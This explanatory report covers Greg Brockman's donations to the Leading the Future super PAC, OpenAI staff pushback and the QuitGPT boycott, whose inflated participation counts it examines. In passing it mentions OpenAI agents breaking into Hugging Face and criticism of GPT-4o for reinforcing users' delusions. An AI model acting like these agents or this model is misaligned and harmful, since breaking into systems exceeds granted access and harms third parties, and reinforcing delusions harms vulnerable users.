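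Public opinion could also have pushed both OpenAI and Leading the Future to change their approach. Most voters were wary of AI, and in May journalists were exposing Build American AI's covert tactics. A group accused of trying to destroy every supporter of AI safety laws had an obvious reason to endorse such a law. OpenAI also had critics inside and outside the company. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic, which funds the network's opponents, was also lobbying for its preferred state laws as a way to build a national standard, so the change went beyond OpenAI and its president's super PAC.

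The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right. A group that takes instructions from OpenAI would endorse a bill after OpenAI does, but so would a group that watches what the largest AI company does and decides that opposition is no longer worthwhile. Drafts of Build American AI's statement, and any messages from Brockman or OpenAI staff to Moffatt and Vlasto in the weeks between the two endorsements, would show whether OpenAI's position came up and whether anyone had asked the network to follow it.

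### What influence OpenAI may have now

The disagreement over audits is evidence that OpenAI does not closely control Leading the Future. OpenAI had endorsed a bill that required audits, and Build American AI objected to that requirement. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon wrote that Leading the Future and the company's global affairs team have "entirely opposite views on certain issues." The network also kept supporting candidates who opposed strict AI rules after endorsing two state laws. If OpenAI could direct the network, the company either did not want to change that spending or did not try.

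The disagreement could still be a deliberate arrangement that helps OpenAI, since the company can support audits in public while a group its president funds argues against them. Nothing public rules this out, but under this theory both agreement and disagreement between the two would count as evidence that they work together. The theory needs independent support, such as a message in which someone at OpenAI welcomes the network's objection.

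Hunt's statement that Moffatt and Vlasto make all the decisions is compatible with Leamer's remark that funders have "a say," because two people can make every decision and still listen carefully to donors. When the network launched, McCune wrote that Andreessen Horowitz aimed to use it to support politicians who understood the promise of AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. So at least one major donor openly described Leading the Future as a means to its own ends. The Brockmans, who gave $25 million, very likely have some way of making their views known. But that influence would be Greg Brockman's, and it would be OpenAI's only to the extent that he used it for the company.

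OpenAI's interests may also influence the network without anyone advocating for them. Sledge describes the network's main backers as OpenAI's president and investors in the company. They all benefit if OpenAI does well, so they have reason to want the network to help it. After June, the network put more effort into defending data centers, which OpenAI needs for Stargate, the $500 billion building project that Altman announced at the White House in January 2025. But every large AI developer needs data centers, so this shift is no better a test of OpenAI's particular influence than the Illinois endorsement.

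In Washington, the network's reputation may matter as much as its relationship with OpenAI. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote that people working on AI policy routinely hear congressional offices say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. He attributed this to OpenAI's top executives funding the network. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with Shantanu Jain's relief at having the June 1 post to show congressional staff.

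If Kasten is right, OpenAI could gain from the network's threats without directing or funding it. A legislator who fears an attack from Leading the Future may become more cautious about supporting anything OpenAI dislikes. The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer has argued that the point of having an executive donate in a "personal capacity" is that the company can disown the gift or take credit for it, as convenient. OpenAI has repeatedly disowned the Brockmans' gifts, and no public evidence shows it taking credit for them. The network can also hurt OpenAI, because lawmakers who mistake the network's views for the company's may not believe OpenAI's lobbyists when they support a bill like SB 315.

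Notes from meetings between OpenAI's lobbyists and congressional offices would show whether the company ever used the network's money as a threat or a promise. Lawmakers and their aides could also say whether it did.

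## How OpenAI employees pushed back, and the $25 million that was not paid

Some OpenAI employees were among the people most bothered by the company's link to Leading the Future. They complained to management for about four months, until Brockman told them on June 11, 2026 that he and Anna had no plans to give the super PAC more money. The couple have not paid $25 million of the $50 million they pledged.

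### Complaints from February to June

Lovely traces the complaints to February, when the Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future had just become public. He based his account on messages from OpenAI's workplace Slack. Lehane wrote a memo that month about the company's own political spending, but it did not settle what employees thought of their president's spending.

By May, employees were taking their concerns to the global affairs team, which Lehane runs. One employee told Transformer that at a tense meeting that month, staff pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. Employees were also unhappy with some of OpenAI's own lobbying, including its early support for the Illinois liability bill. Those who thought OpenAI itself was lobbying for weak rules had less reason to see its president's super PAC as separate from the company.

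Only one employee's account of the meeting is public, and Transformer does not report how Lehane answered. According to that employee, the staff wanted OpenAI to explain itself. Nothing in the account suggests that they asked the Brockmans to keep their money.

On June 1, Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees the post in which OpenAI called the donations personal. Several welcomed it, but the argument continued on Slack. One employee warned that researchers would leave for Anthropic, and 24 people reacted to the message with "agree". Kwon replied on June 2.

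The twenty-four employees who reacted were a small part of OpenAI's staff, but Slack shows who has reacted to a message, so they were agreeing with a warning to management under their own names. The following month, many more signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former safety employees, put the number of OpenAI signers at 394 in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. That number indicates how many employees would take a public position on AI policy, but it doesn't measure opposition to Brockman's donations because the petition did not concern the super PAC.

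On June 11, Brockman himself wrote to the staff, "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company," and added that it had become a distraction for people there. He said that he and Anna had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time." *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes another part of the message, in which he said he had been thinking hard about how to "turn the ship on it."

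That phrase could mean he hoped to change how Leading the Future behaved, or only that he wanted to loosen his own connection to it. In the published passages, he does not say he regretted the first $25 million or mention the gift to MAGA Inc.

### Why researchers have leverage

OpenAI's researchers have more leverage than most employees who dislike their company president's politics, because few people can do their work and competitors want to hire them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for talent pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Replacing one of them could therefore cost several times what the Brockmans still owed on their pledge.

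Some researchers also have favorable vesting schedules, so they own the shares in their pay packages sooner and give up less by leaving. The companies have let researchers speak freely on X, so a dispute that would stay internal at other companies can quickly become public. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

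The warning about Anthropic was also pointed because Anthropic competes with OpenAI for the same people and its chief executive was funding the other side of the super PAC fight. A researcher who objected to Leading the Future could keep working on the most advanced models at a company whose political money went toward candidates and groups that favored tighter rules.

OpenAI's leaders had seen a threat of staff departures work before. In November 2023, the board removed Altman, and Brockman quit in protest. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis, after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. Altman and Brockman returned within days. Brockman therefore had personal reasons to take such a threat seriously, but the one in 2026 was much weaker than the one in 2023, when staff wanted their leaders back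 and had Microsoft's offer. This time, a few dozen people at most had endorsed a prediction about what other researchers might do, and nobody appears to have publicly resigned over the super PAC.

It was also easy to give the researchers what they wanted, so even a small threat could be enough. OpenAI did not have to delay a product or give up revenue, and the Brockmans would keep $25 million. The main downside was the harm to Brockman's relations with Leading the Future and its other donors.

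Researchers told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers, including on a California bill requiring independent audits, which OpenAI backed at the last minute. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The employees had reason to exaggerate their influence, but their account is somewhat more credible because a source who was annoyed by that influence also described it. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside the company but said that what it saw in its own technology ultimately determined its positions.

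### What employees gave to the other side

In July, WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees and one former employee had donated more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers had set up partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. He had worked on ways to reduce AI's harms to society, and he told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held private companies accountable.

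Three researchers, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave Guardrails $5,000 each, according to Fearn. The named gifts make up the $215,000, so the other donors' contributions were either small or not yet public.

Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that spent about $2.5 million supporting Bores. He also gave $7,000 each to Bores and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat running for the House, and $14,000 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53 and was also a House candidate. That $14,000 is twice what one person may normally give a candidate for a primary and general election combined, so the campaign may have had to return some of it or credit it to someone else. Cerón Uribe's disclosed gifts came to at least $428,000.

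Other employees gave to candidates within those limits. A table that Transformer compiled from federal records lists 11 OpenAI employees who had given to Wiener or Bores by about early June. Nine gave the full $7,000 to at least one of the two men. Most were researchers or engineers, and one was a lawyer. Wolfe, Wu and Steele each gave the maximum to both candidates, for a total of $19,000 each including their Guardrails gifts.

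| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Seven current OpenAI employees and one former employee | Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 |
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| People who listed OpenAI as their employer | Campaigns of Bores, Wiener and Rutinel | About $220,000 |

The employees gave roughly $635,000 in total, or about two and a half cents for every dollar the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. If the couple's gift to MAGA Inc. is included, the employees gave little more than one cent for every dollar. Cerón Uribe alone gave two-thirds of the employees' total. The other gifts look like those of well-paid people giving about as much as the law allows to candidates they liked, which happens at many companies.

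The employees' money went further than these totals suggest. Candidates decide how to spend donations to their campaigns, while a super PAC has to guess what would help. Broadcasters must also sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates shortly before an election, while super PACs pay market rates. The money also mattered a great deal to Guardrails, which reported about $742,000 in receipts through June 30 and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections. If all $215,000 had arrived by then, current and former OpenAI employees supplied nearly 30 percent of its funds. Leading the Future's main committee had raised a hundred times as much as Guardrails.

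Fearn suggests that the employees' job titles may matter more than the size of their checks. Sneha Revanur of Encode made the same case, saying that the people with the best view of AI's risks were worried. Legislators who hear from the industry that strict rules are unnecessary would reasonably want to know that some of its safety researchers disagree. But knowing how a model can fail does not make someone an expert on which law would prevent that failure. The donors were also a small, self-selected group, and other OpenAI researchers may have agreed with Leading the Future or not cared.

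### The missed payment

The second $25 million was part of the money advertised at Leading the Future's launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in August 2025 that the network had $100 million behind it, which equals Andreessen Horowitz's eventual $50 million plus the Brockmans' $50 million pledge. About a quarter of the advertised money was therefore never paid. It may still have had some effect, because a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill in the fall of 2025 would have heard about a $100 million fund without knowing how much of it was only pledged.

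Leading the Future said the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and the same amount in 2026. They made the first payment in September. In February 2026, the super PAC told The New York Times that the second would come by the end of March, according to Stan. Andreessen and Horowitz gave their own second $25 million that month. The Brockmans paid nothing in the first or second quarter.

The committee's public report for March, due in April, showed no new gift from either Brockman. But readers could not tell from the report whether the gift was late or the donor had changed his mind. In mid-July, five weeks after Brockman's message to staff, Fearn still described the $25 million already paid as half of the couple's commitment and gave no sign that they might not pay the rest.

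The reversal became public on September 30, when Theodore Schleifer and Mike Isaac of The New York Times reported on the Slack message. The Brockmans' representative and Leading the Future declined to comment to the Times. The Wall Street Journal also reported the reversal, and Lovely published a fuller account of the Slack exchanges on October 2.

Brockman's silence for those 16 weeks helped Leading the Future. On June 11 its affiliate Think Big was still campaigning against Bores, whose primary was 12 days away. If Brockman had said publicly that he was giving no more money, Bores could have used that in an ad. Few people outside OpenAI could act on the assurance its employees had received, and candidates and legislators went on believing through the summer that the network might soon have another $25 million to spend.

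### Why the Brockmans stopped paying

Lovely's headline says that employees "forced" Brockman to back down. Yildirim says he retreated after intense public backlash. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Curi mentions the unpaid gift alongside researchers' open criticism of the super PAC, without saying that one caused the other.

None of these sources could have known how the couple decided. The Slack messages that Lovely obtained are dated records of what people wrote at work. They are much better evidence than memories collected months later, but they would not contain a conversation between Greg and Anna Brockman at home. Half the pledge was hers, and she was not one of the employees complaining or answering complaints. Transformer had one employee's account of a meeting with Lehane, who wasn't the donor. Guardrails had no inside knowledge of the decision,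 and it had an obvious interest in crediting employees because it was raising money from them.

Several events that might seem to explain why Brockman announced his decision to staff in June happened later. Two of them are among the signs Yildirim lists that Leading the Future had become a liability to its allies. Politico reported in July that the group was known as "the Death Star" of AI politics, and in September about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers signed a letter urging their party's leaders to reject its money. WIRED's report on the employees' donations also came after the announcement, as did OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. These events may still have helped Brockman stick to his decision.

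The missed payment is harder to explain, because the March 31 deadline passed before the meeting with Lehane and the warning about Anthropic. The Brockmans may have already decided not to pay, in which case the arguments of May and June only led Brockman to say so. They may also have just been late, and those arguments may then have persuaded them not to pay at all. The filings don't show which happened. Donors can also postpone a gift for ordinary reasons, such as needing to sell shares first or seeing that the group has plenty of cash.

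Staff pressure is the explanation with the best direct evidence. It began in February, before the missed deadline, and was intense in the days before June 11. Brockman himself linked the pressure to his decision when he wrote about the distraction for "people here" and then, in the next sentence quoted, about his plans for the money. But he was writing to employees, and people announcing a decision tend to give the reason their audience most wants to hear. He might have explained it differently to customers or to Leading the Future.

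Brockman may also have withheld the money because he disliked what the network was doing. He reportedly felt uneasy about the campaign against Bores, and in May he had publicly disagreed with some of the group's spending. His disagreement could have started early enough to explain the missed deadline, since Leading the Future had named Bores as its first target in November 2025. But the first attack ads had run by January, and the super PAC still expected the money in February. Brockman also did not publicly ask it to leave Bores alone.

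By early June, eight OpenAI employees, including some researchers, had given money to Bores, while Brockman was helping to fund a network that was trying to defeat him. Brockman's unease about the campaign may also have come partly from what those colleagues told him.

The reason Brockman stated most clearly was damage to OpenAI's reputation. He said the super PAC kept "reflecting on the company." Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, which wants companies to disclose more of their political spending, told Fearn that executives' contributions can pose a serious risk to a company. He thought boards should consider that risk when an executive's politics overlap with the company's business. OpenAI had a further reason to worry because, as 鉅亨網 noted, it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But this explanation overlaps with staff pressure, since employees'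 complaints were partly about the company's reputation and a researcher embarrassed to work at OpenAI might leave.

The case that the boycott caused the decision is weaker. QuitGPT began early enough to affect the March payment, and by June 17 it was claiming 700,000 pledges, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). But Brockman's published remarks do not mention customers or cancelled subscriptions, and he made no concession to the boycotters over the gift to MAGA Inc. If he had mainly been trying to win back customers, he would also have had good reason to announce the decision publicly, but he told only his staff.

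The organizers tried to make the super PAC's money a liability. On QuitGPT's website *Bleeding the Future*, they ask politicians to refuse it and say they have assembled more than 50 grassroots groups behind that request. They describe Leading the Future as something that "ChatGPT & Palantir built," which links the super PAC to the product that OpenAI most needs people to like. Brockman told staff he felt terrible about that association. The page mentions the fake "doomer" account that journalists exposed around the start of June, so the current version is too recent to show what the organizers were doing in March. The boycott may have worked indirectly, by making the donations more embarrassing for employees who then complained. Testing that would require messages in which employees mention the boycott.

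Staff complaints, intensified by bad publicity, probably led Brockman to rule out another donation for the time being and to tell employees so. The evidence doesn't establish that the complaints forced his decision, because the couple had already let one deadline pass and nobody has shown that they would otherwise have paid.

### After the message

Brockman committed to less than news reports suggested when they said he had backed out, scrapped his plans or pulled his support. His words, "no plans" and "at this time," left him free to donate later. He did not ask Leading the Future to return any money, and he made no promise about other political groups. So far he appears to have kept to what he said.

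Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent, so it probably would have saved another $25 million at least until the next election. The unpaid gift therefore mattered more as a sign that a founding donor was unhappy than as a limit on what the network could do in 2026.

At the start of October, within days of the Times story, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers who then wrote the open letter. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust," while they said the company had put its corporate interests before safety, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak in ways that had previously been normal at OpenAI.

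No public evidence connects the firings to Leading the Future, but they are relevant to whether staff could apply the same pressure again. The campaign against the super PAC depended on employees criticizing an executive where their managers could read it, and the public knows about it because someone showed the Slack messages to reporters. Researchers with rare skills can still leave for a competitor, whatever OpenAI's rules are. Employees who are easier to replace risk more by objecting, and after October they had more reason to consider that risk.

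OpenAI has moved closer to what the employees wanted on safety rules. Lehane said in September that it was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI developers. But it still agrees with much of what Leading the Future says about data centers. Yildirim reports that OpenAI is one of the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians on standards for data centers and to prevent moratoriums on building them. The group is due to start work in 2027. This time OpenAI is giving its support as a company, so it could not describe that support as an executive's personal choice.

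## What QuitGPT asked for and what its numbers count

The QuitGPT boycott began months before OpenAI said on June 1, 2026 that the Brockmans' donations were personal. Its website was online by February 3. Some accounts date the campaign to January, which is plausible because MAGA Inc.'s filing became public at the start of that month. The boycott was at least three weeks old when OpenAI made a new agreement with the Pentagon in late February, though Common Dreams reported that QuitGPT went online just after the agreement. The agreement brought the campaign far more attention and changed its demands, which may be why some people thought the agreement had caused the boycott.

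### Who started it and what they objected to

The organizers described themselves on QuitGPT's early website as "democracy activists" worried that AI companies were contributing to authoritarianism in the United States. They did not list their names. By mid-February they had added that some had spoken out publicly and others were anonymous. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* called them a loose coalition of activists and digital organizers.

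QuitGPT's organizers told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information in the public interest, that "the spark was really the Greg Brockman donation" of $25 million to MAGA Inc. (*Raving Against the Machine*, 2026). OpenAI had started as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity, and they thought its president's support for Trump's super PAC should have been a much bigger story. Friends they told about it said they would just switch to another chatbot. The organizers put much of their early effort into social media, and by their count the first Instagram post got 20 million views. A spokesperson later told The New Arab that the campaign's posts had drawn more than 200 million views in five weeks (*AI, ethics, and global conflict*, 2026).

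The MAGA Inc. gift was easier to explain in an Instagram post than the equally large gift to Leading the Future, because most people have an opinion of Trump and few had heard of an AI super PAC. It also became public when many people were angry at the administration over ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, whose agents killed two people in Minneapolis that January.

QuitGPT separately complained about OpenAI's link to ICE. Townhall (2026), citing FedScoop, reported that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, used GPT-4 in an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" to assess candidates for jobs at ICE. The tool assessed job applicants, not immigrants, so the connection was real but much looser than slogans about "ICE enablers" suggest.

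The organizers listed many other grievances on the website. They blamed ChatGPT for mental-health crises and emotional dependence, and objected to OpenAI's advertising plans, data centers and move away from its nonprofit mission.

Some of QuitGPT's claims about money treated OpenAI and its executives as one donor. It wrote that "they" had given Trump 26 times as much as any other major AI company, apparently by adding the Brockmans' $25 million to the $1 million that Sam Altman gave the inaugural fund. It also called OpenAI the "top spender" behind Leading the Future, although that money was the Brockmans' own and Andreessen and Horowitz had given as much. QuitGPT was more careful with its slogan that OpenAI executives were "Trump's biggest donors," explaining further down the page that this referred to MAGA Inc.'s latest filing and that Crypto.com had given more over the whole year. Supporters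 who repeated the slogan usually left out this explanation.

### The theory of a narrow, easy boycott

Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made the best-known argument for the campaign in a March essay for The Guardian. The Irish Examiner also ran it, under the title *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. Bregman argued that the most effective boycotts focus narrowly on one clear target and are easy because good alternatives exist.

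His model for a narrow boycott was Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents boycotted the city's buses in 1955 to protest against segregation. "OpenAI is our bus company," he wrote. His examples of easy boycotts were those of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, when customers could buy another brand. He thought #DeleteFacebook and calls to boycott Amazon had failed because they required too much of people. Those who left Facebook lost their photos and contacts, whereas cancelling ChatGPT took ten seconds.

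QuitGPT reasoned that ChatGPT was the largest chatbot, but that OpenAI was losing money and market share, and that many of its users were young, progressive and unaware of the alternatives. The organizers recommended privacy-focused or open-source services such as Confer and Lumo, or Claude and Gemini from the large companies, and warned against using Elon Musk's Grok. They hoped that making an example of ChatGPT would "make CEOs think twice" about siding with Trump. Leading the Future was trying to make an example of Alex Bores in much the same way.

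Bregman's historical examples support his theory less well than he suggests. The Montgomery boycott was narrow but not at all easy, since by his own account people walked and drove to work for 381 days. A federal court case, as well as the lost fares, helped end segregation on the buses. Bregman also chose famous successes, and testing whether being narrow and easy makes a boycott work would require counting the forgotten boycotts that were narrow and easy but failed.

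Someone who can leave ChatGPT in ten seconds can come back just as fast, so an executive may doubt how strongly that customer feels. But OpenAI loses the same amount of money from a cancelled subscription whether the customer is furious or mildly annoyed.

Switching is also harder for organizations than for individuals, because they may have to replace a model built into a product. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* disclosed that its author's organization, OneDay Health, still used an OpenAI model in a clinical decision tool and had received free credits for it. QuitGPT did try to reach institutions. Its organizers told Psst.org that a supporter at the University of Edinburgh had gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than a million dollars a year.

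Subscribers did not directly pay for the gift to MAGA Inc., so the headline on Bregman's essay, about subscriptions "bankrolling authoritarianism," also makes the link sound more direct than it was. The better argument is that a boycott would cost Greg Brockman his own money if it lowered OpenAI's value.

### From donations to surveillance and weapons

At first QuitGPT promised to end its boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to "STOP all donations to Trump, Republicans, and their Big Tech SuperPAC." A few people could have met that demand with a public statement, without hurting OpenAI's business. The demand was broad in one respect: it covered gifts to any Republican, including one who wanted strict AI rules. By mid-February the organizers had changed the heading above the demand from "Stop Buying Elections" to "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism," but they kept the demand itself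 the same.

Anthropic had a military contract worth up to $200 million, and the Defense Department wanted to use its models without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused because it feared they would be used for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Trump said he would order federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours of the talks breaking down on February 27, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026). This was a new agreement, separate from the prototype award that OpenAI had received in June 2025.

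QuitGPT rewrote its website to focus on the news. The Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises* quotes the new headline as "ChatGPT takes Trump's killer robot deal. It's time to quit." The organizers wrote that OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose," including killer robots and mass surveillance.

OpenAI disputed that. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons, Local News Matters (2026) reported. On March 2 the company announced that it had added safeguards to the contract. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," according to The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*. QuitGPT was therefore presenting as settled something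 that OpenAI said the contract ruled out. But there was serious disagreement about how much the limits were worth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called them "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. He later apologized for the memo's tone and said the memo was out of date. He was also hardly neutral, because Anthropic had just lost the work.

On March 3 protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Their main demand, according to Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'* (2026), was that OpenAI make a public, legally binding commitment to stay out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* counted about three dozen people. Some came because of data centers or billionaires, one because he thought AI could kill everyone, and another because he objected to how the government had treated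 Anthropic. Several had never needed to quit ChatGPT because they already preferred Claude. Platformer concluded that QuitGPT felt "less like a coherent boycott" than an early test of whether unease about AI could become organized politics.

The small crowd is a poor measure of how many people had stopped using ChatGPT, since people could quit without traveling to San Francisco and the protest was organized within days. The mixture of motives is more informative, and it also appeared online. In a post that Townhall reproduced, one new member of the boycott added the hashtag #Keep4o, the slogan of users who wanted OpenAI to keep its GPT-4o model. QuitGPT had criticized that model for reinforcing delusions.

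By May the organizers had added demands about how OpenAI's AI is used to their original demand about donations. They told Psst.org that OpenAI's executives must stop all donations to Trump and to "Big Tech SuperPACs," and that the company must refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They no longer mentioned Republicans in general. They would end the boycott only after verification that OpenAI had met the demands, and they also wanted "significant proof" that the company had changed direction.

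Those terms are much harder to satisfy. Brockman can decide alone to stop giving, and the public can check FEC filings for new gifts to super PACs. Outsiders have no comparable way to check how the military uses a model on a classified network. A company also has less reason to make one concession if the boycott will continue until it makes several others. But the wider agenda gave people who did not care about campaign finance a reason to join.

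The campaign attracted well-known supporters. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that Mark Ruffalo promoted it to his followers in February, and Bregman also counted the singer Katy Perry as a supporter. The organizers named former congressman Jamaal Bowman and former New York mayor Bill de Blasio among their backers. Business commentator Scott Galloway was running his own campaign to get people to unsubscribe from technology companies, and he refocused it on ChatGPT partly because of QuitGPT. Students organized at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia and several other universities, and a group at Berkeley planned a QuitGPT rave.

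### How 17,000 sign-ups became 4.5 million actions

QuitGPT's public total counts what it calls actions, which need not be cancelled subscriptions. The earliest version of the website labelled the number "have joined the boycott." By mid-February the organizers had changed the label to "have taken action as part of the boycott," with a note explaining that this meant people who had shared the campaign on social media or joined on the website.

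The organizers later widened the definition again. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* (2026), a blog post from March 5, traced a claim that 2.5 million people had stopped using ChatGPT to QuitGPT's website, where the organizers called the number an estimate based on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data." They still used this description in June, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

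| Date in 2026 | Total | What people had reportedly done | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | About 17,000 | Signed up on the website | TechRadar |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Joined on the website or shared the campaign | Tom's Guide |
| Late February, before the Pentagon agreement | 1.2 million | "Joined" the boycott | A comment on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* |
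| March 2 | 1.5 million | Cancelled, shared or signed up | Farrant |
| March 5 | 2.5 million | Signed or shared, plus an estimate from app data | TechRounder |
| April 22 | Over 4 million | "Signed the petition" | The New Arab |
| Early May | 4.5 million | Joined through social media and the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |
| June 10 | 4 million | Signed or shared, plus an estimate from app data | Tom's Guide |

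If the two mid-February figures come from about the same day, only one in forty of the people in the displayed total had signed up on the website. Tom's Guide reported "tens of thousands" of sign-ups alongside the 700,000, which would make the proportion somewhat higher. Either way, most of the total must have come from social media shares. Sharing a post takes less effort than cancelling a subscription, and people can do it without ever having used ChatGPT.

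QuitGPT's count had already passed 1.2 million before the Pentagon agreement, and it then grew by about 1.3 million in little more than a week. Part of that growth may have come from a change in method, because the organizers began including app usage data between mid-February and March 5. Many people deleted ChatGPT the weekend of the agreement, and an estimate based on app data would include some who were angry about the Pentagon but had never heard of QuitGPT or Brockman's donations.

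The total also adds three kinds of evidence together, so someone who signed the petition, shared a post and then deleted the app could appear in it three times. The organizers have not explained how they remove duplicates or whether they subtract people who come back. The drop from 4.5 million in May to 4 million in June is probably rounding on the website, but it is hard to be sure with an estimate like this.

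The total could also miss people, such as a subscriber who read about the gift to MAGA Inc. and cancelled without signing or sharing anything. It is therefore better evidence of how far the campaign's message spread than of how many customers OpenAI lost, which could be higher or lower than the total.

In May, the organizers told Psst.org that they had directly caused more than 200,000 subscription cancellations, under 5 percent of the 4.5 million they claimed in the same interview. They did not explain how they arrived at this figure either, and Psst.org noted that it had not verified it. Yet in its introduction to the interview, Psst.org credits the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel their subscriptions.

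Other outlets made similar mistakes. Common Dreams described the March figure of 1.5 million as people who had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT, and The Business Standard reported that 2.5 million users had "already left," although it also mentioned the pledges and shares. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) more accurately described the 2.5 million as people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott. By September, QuitGPT itself wrote that it had inspired "millions of people to delete ChatGPT," which its published estimates do not establish.

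On June 17, Everything PR reported in a headline that QuitGPT had reached 700,000 pledges. The campaign had displayed that number in February, and by June its website showed 4 million. The updated article, *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026), now dates the figure to mid-February. Readers of the original headline could have concluded that the boycott took off after OpenAI's June 1 post, or that it was much smaller than the organizers were claiming by then.

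### The share sale and the pledge against Leading the Future

In the second week of June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a possible public share sale, QuitGPT issued a statement comparing the company to a "greedy optimization" algorithm. Such an algorithm takes whichever step looks best at the moment and ignores where it will lead. The statement fitted the campaign's earlier complaint that OpenAI had put money ahead of its mission. A share sale could make the boycott more of a threat, because investors valuing the company would want to know whether its customers were leaving.

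Tom's Guide reported the statement on June 10. The next day, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future more money. QuitGPT had been asking for this since February, but the organizers wanted a commitment that also covered gifts to Trump.

Over the summer the organizers focused more on politicians. Their pledge campaign, Bleeding the Future, is against Leading the Future's money. By mid-September the groups behind it included the climate organization Sunrise, the progressive network Indivisible and End Citizens United, which works on campaign finance. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York signed the pledge, as did the House candidates Tom Perriello and Angela Gonzales-Torres. All five are Democrats. QuitGPT also runs a tracker headed "Did ChatGPT Buy Your Rep?"

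The campaign recruits volunteers through an online form, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, which urges people to press their politicians before the November election. Like the first website, the form treats the donors as companies, describing the super PAC as a project of OpenAI, Palantir and venture capital executives. It gives the super PAC's size as $140 million in the main text and $200 million in the link preview. The smaller figure matches the network's own claim from April.

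A more basic limitation of the pledge is that super PACs cannot give to candidates, so a politician who signs has no contribution to refuse. Leading the Future can still run ads for that politician. Signers can publicly condemn the group, as the form also asks. That is easy for a politician such as Markey, who sponsors AI legislation and whom the network was unlikely to support, but it would be harder for one of the Democrats the network did support.

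## Whether the boycott hurt OpenAI

Some people left ChatGPT in 2026 because of OpenAI's politics, but the company kept growing, and its known user and revenue figures show no clear effect from the boycott. The strongest sign of customers leaving came on the weekend after the Pentagon agreement. By then, QuitGPT had been campaigning about the Brockmans' donations for several weeks.

### The jump in uninstalls

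On Saturday, February 28, the day after Altman announced the agreement, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before, according to an estimate by the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, the firm's analyst Lee (2026) also reported that daily uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 averaged 200 percent above their level in the previous 30 days.

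Lee did not publish how many people delete the app on an ordinary day, so it is hard to tell from the percentages how many left. Four days of uninstalls at three times the usual rate add up to eight extra days' worth. That would be 80,000 extra people if 10,000 Americans normally delete ChatGPT each day, or 800,000 if 100,000 do. Some of them may have reinstalled the app later or kept using the website, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription.

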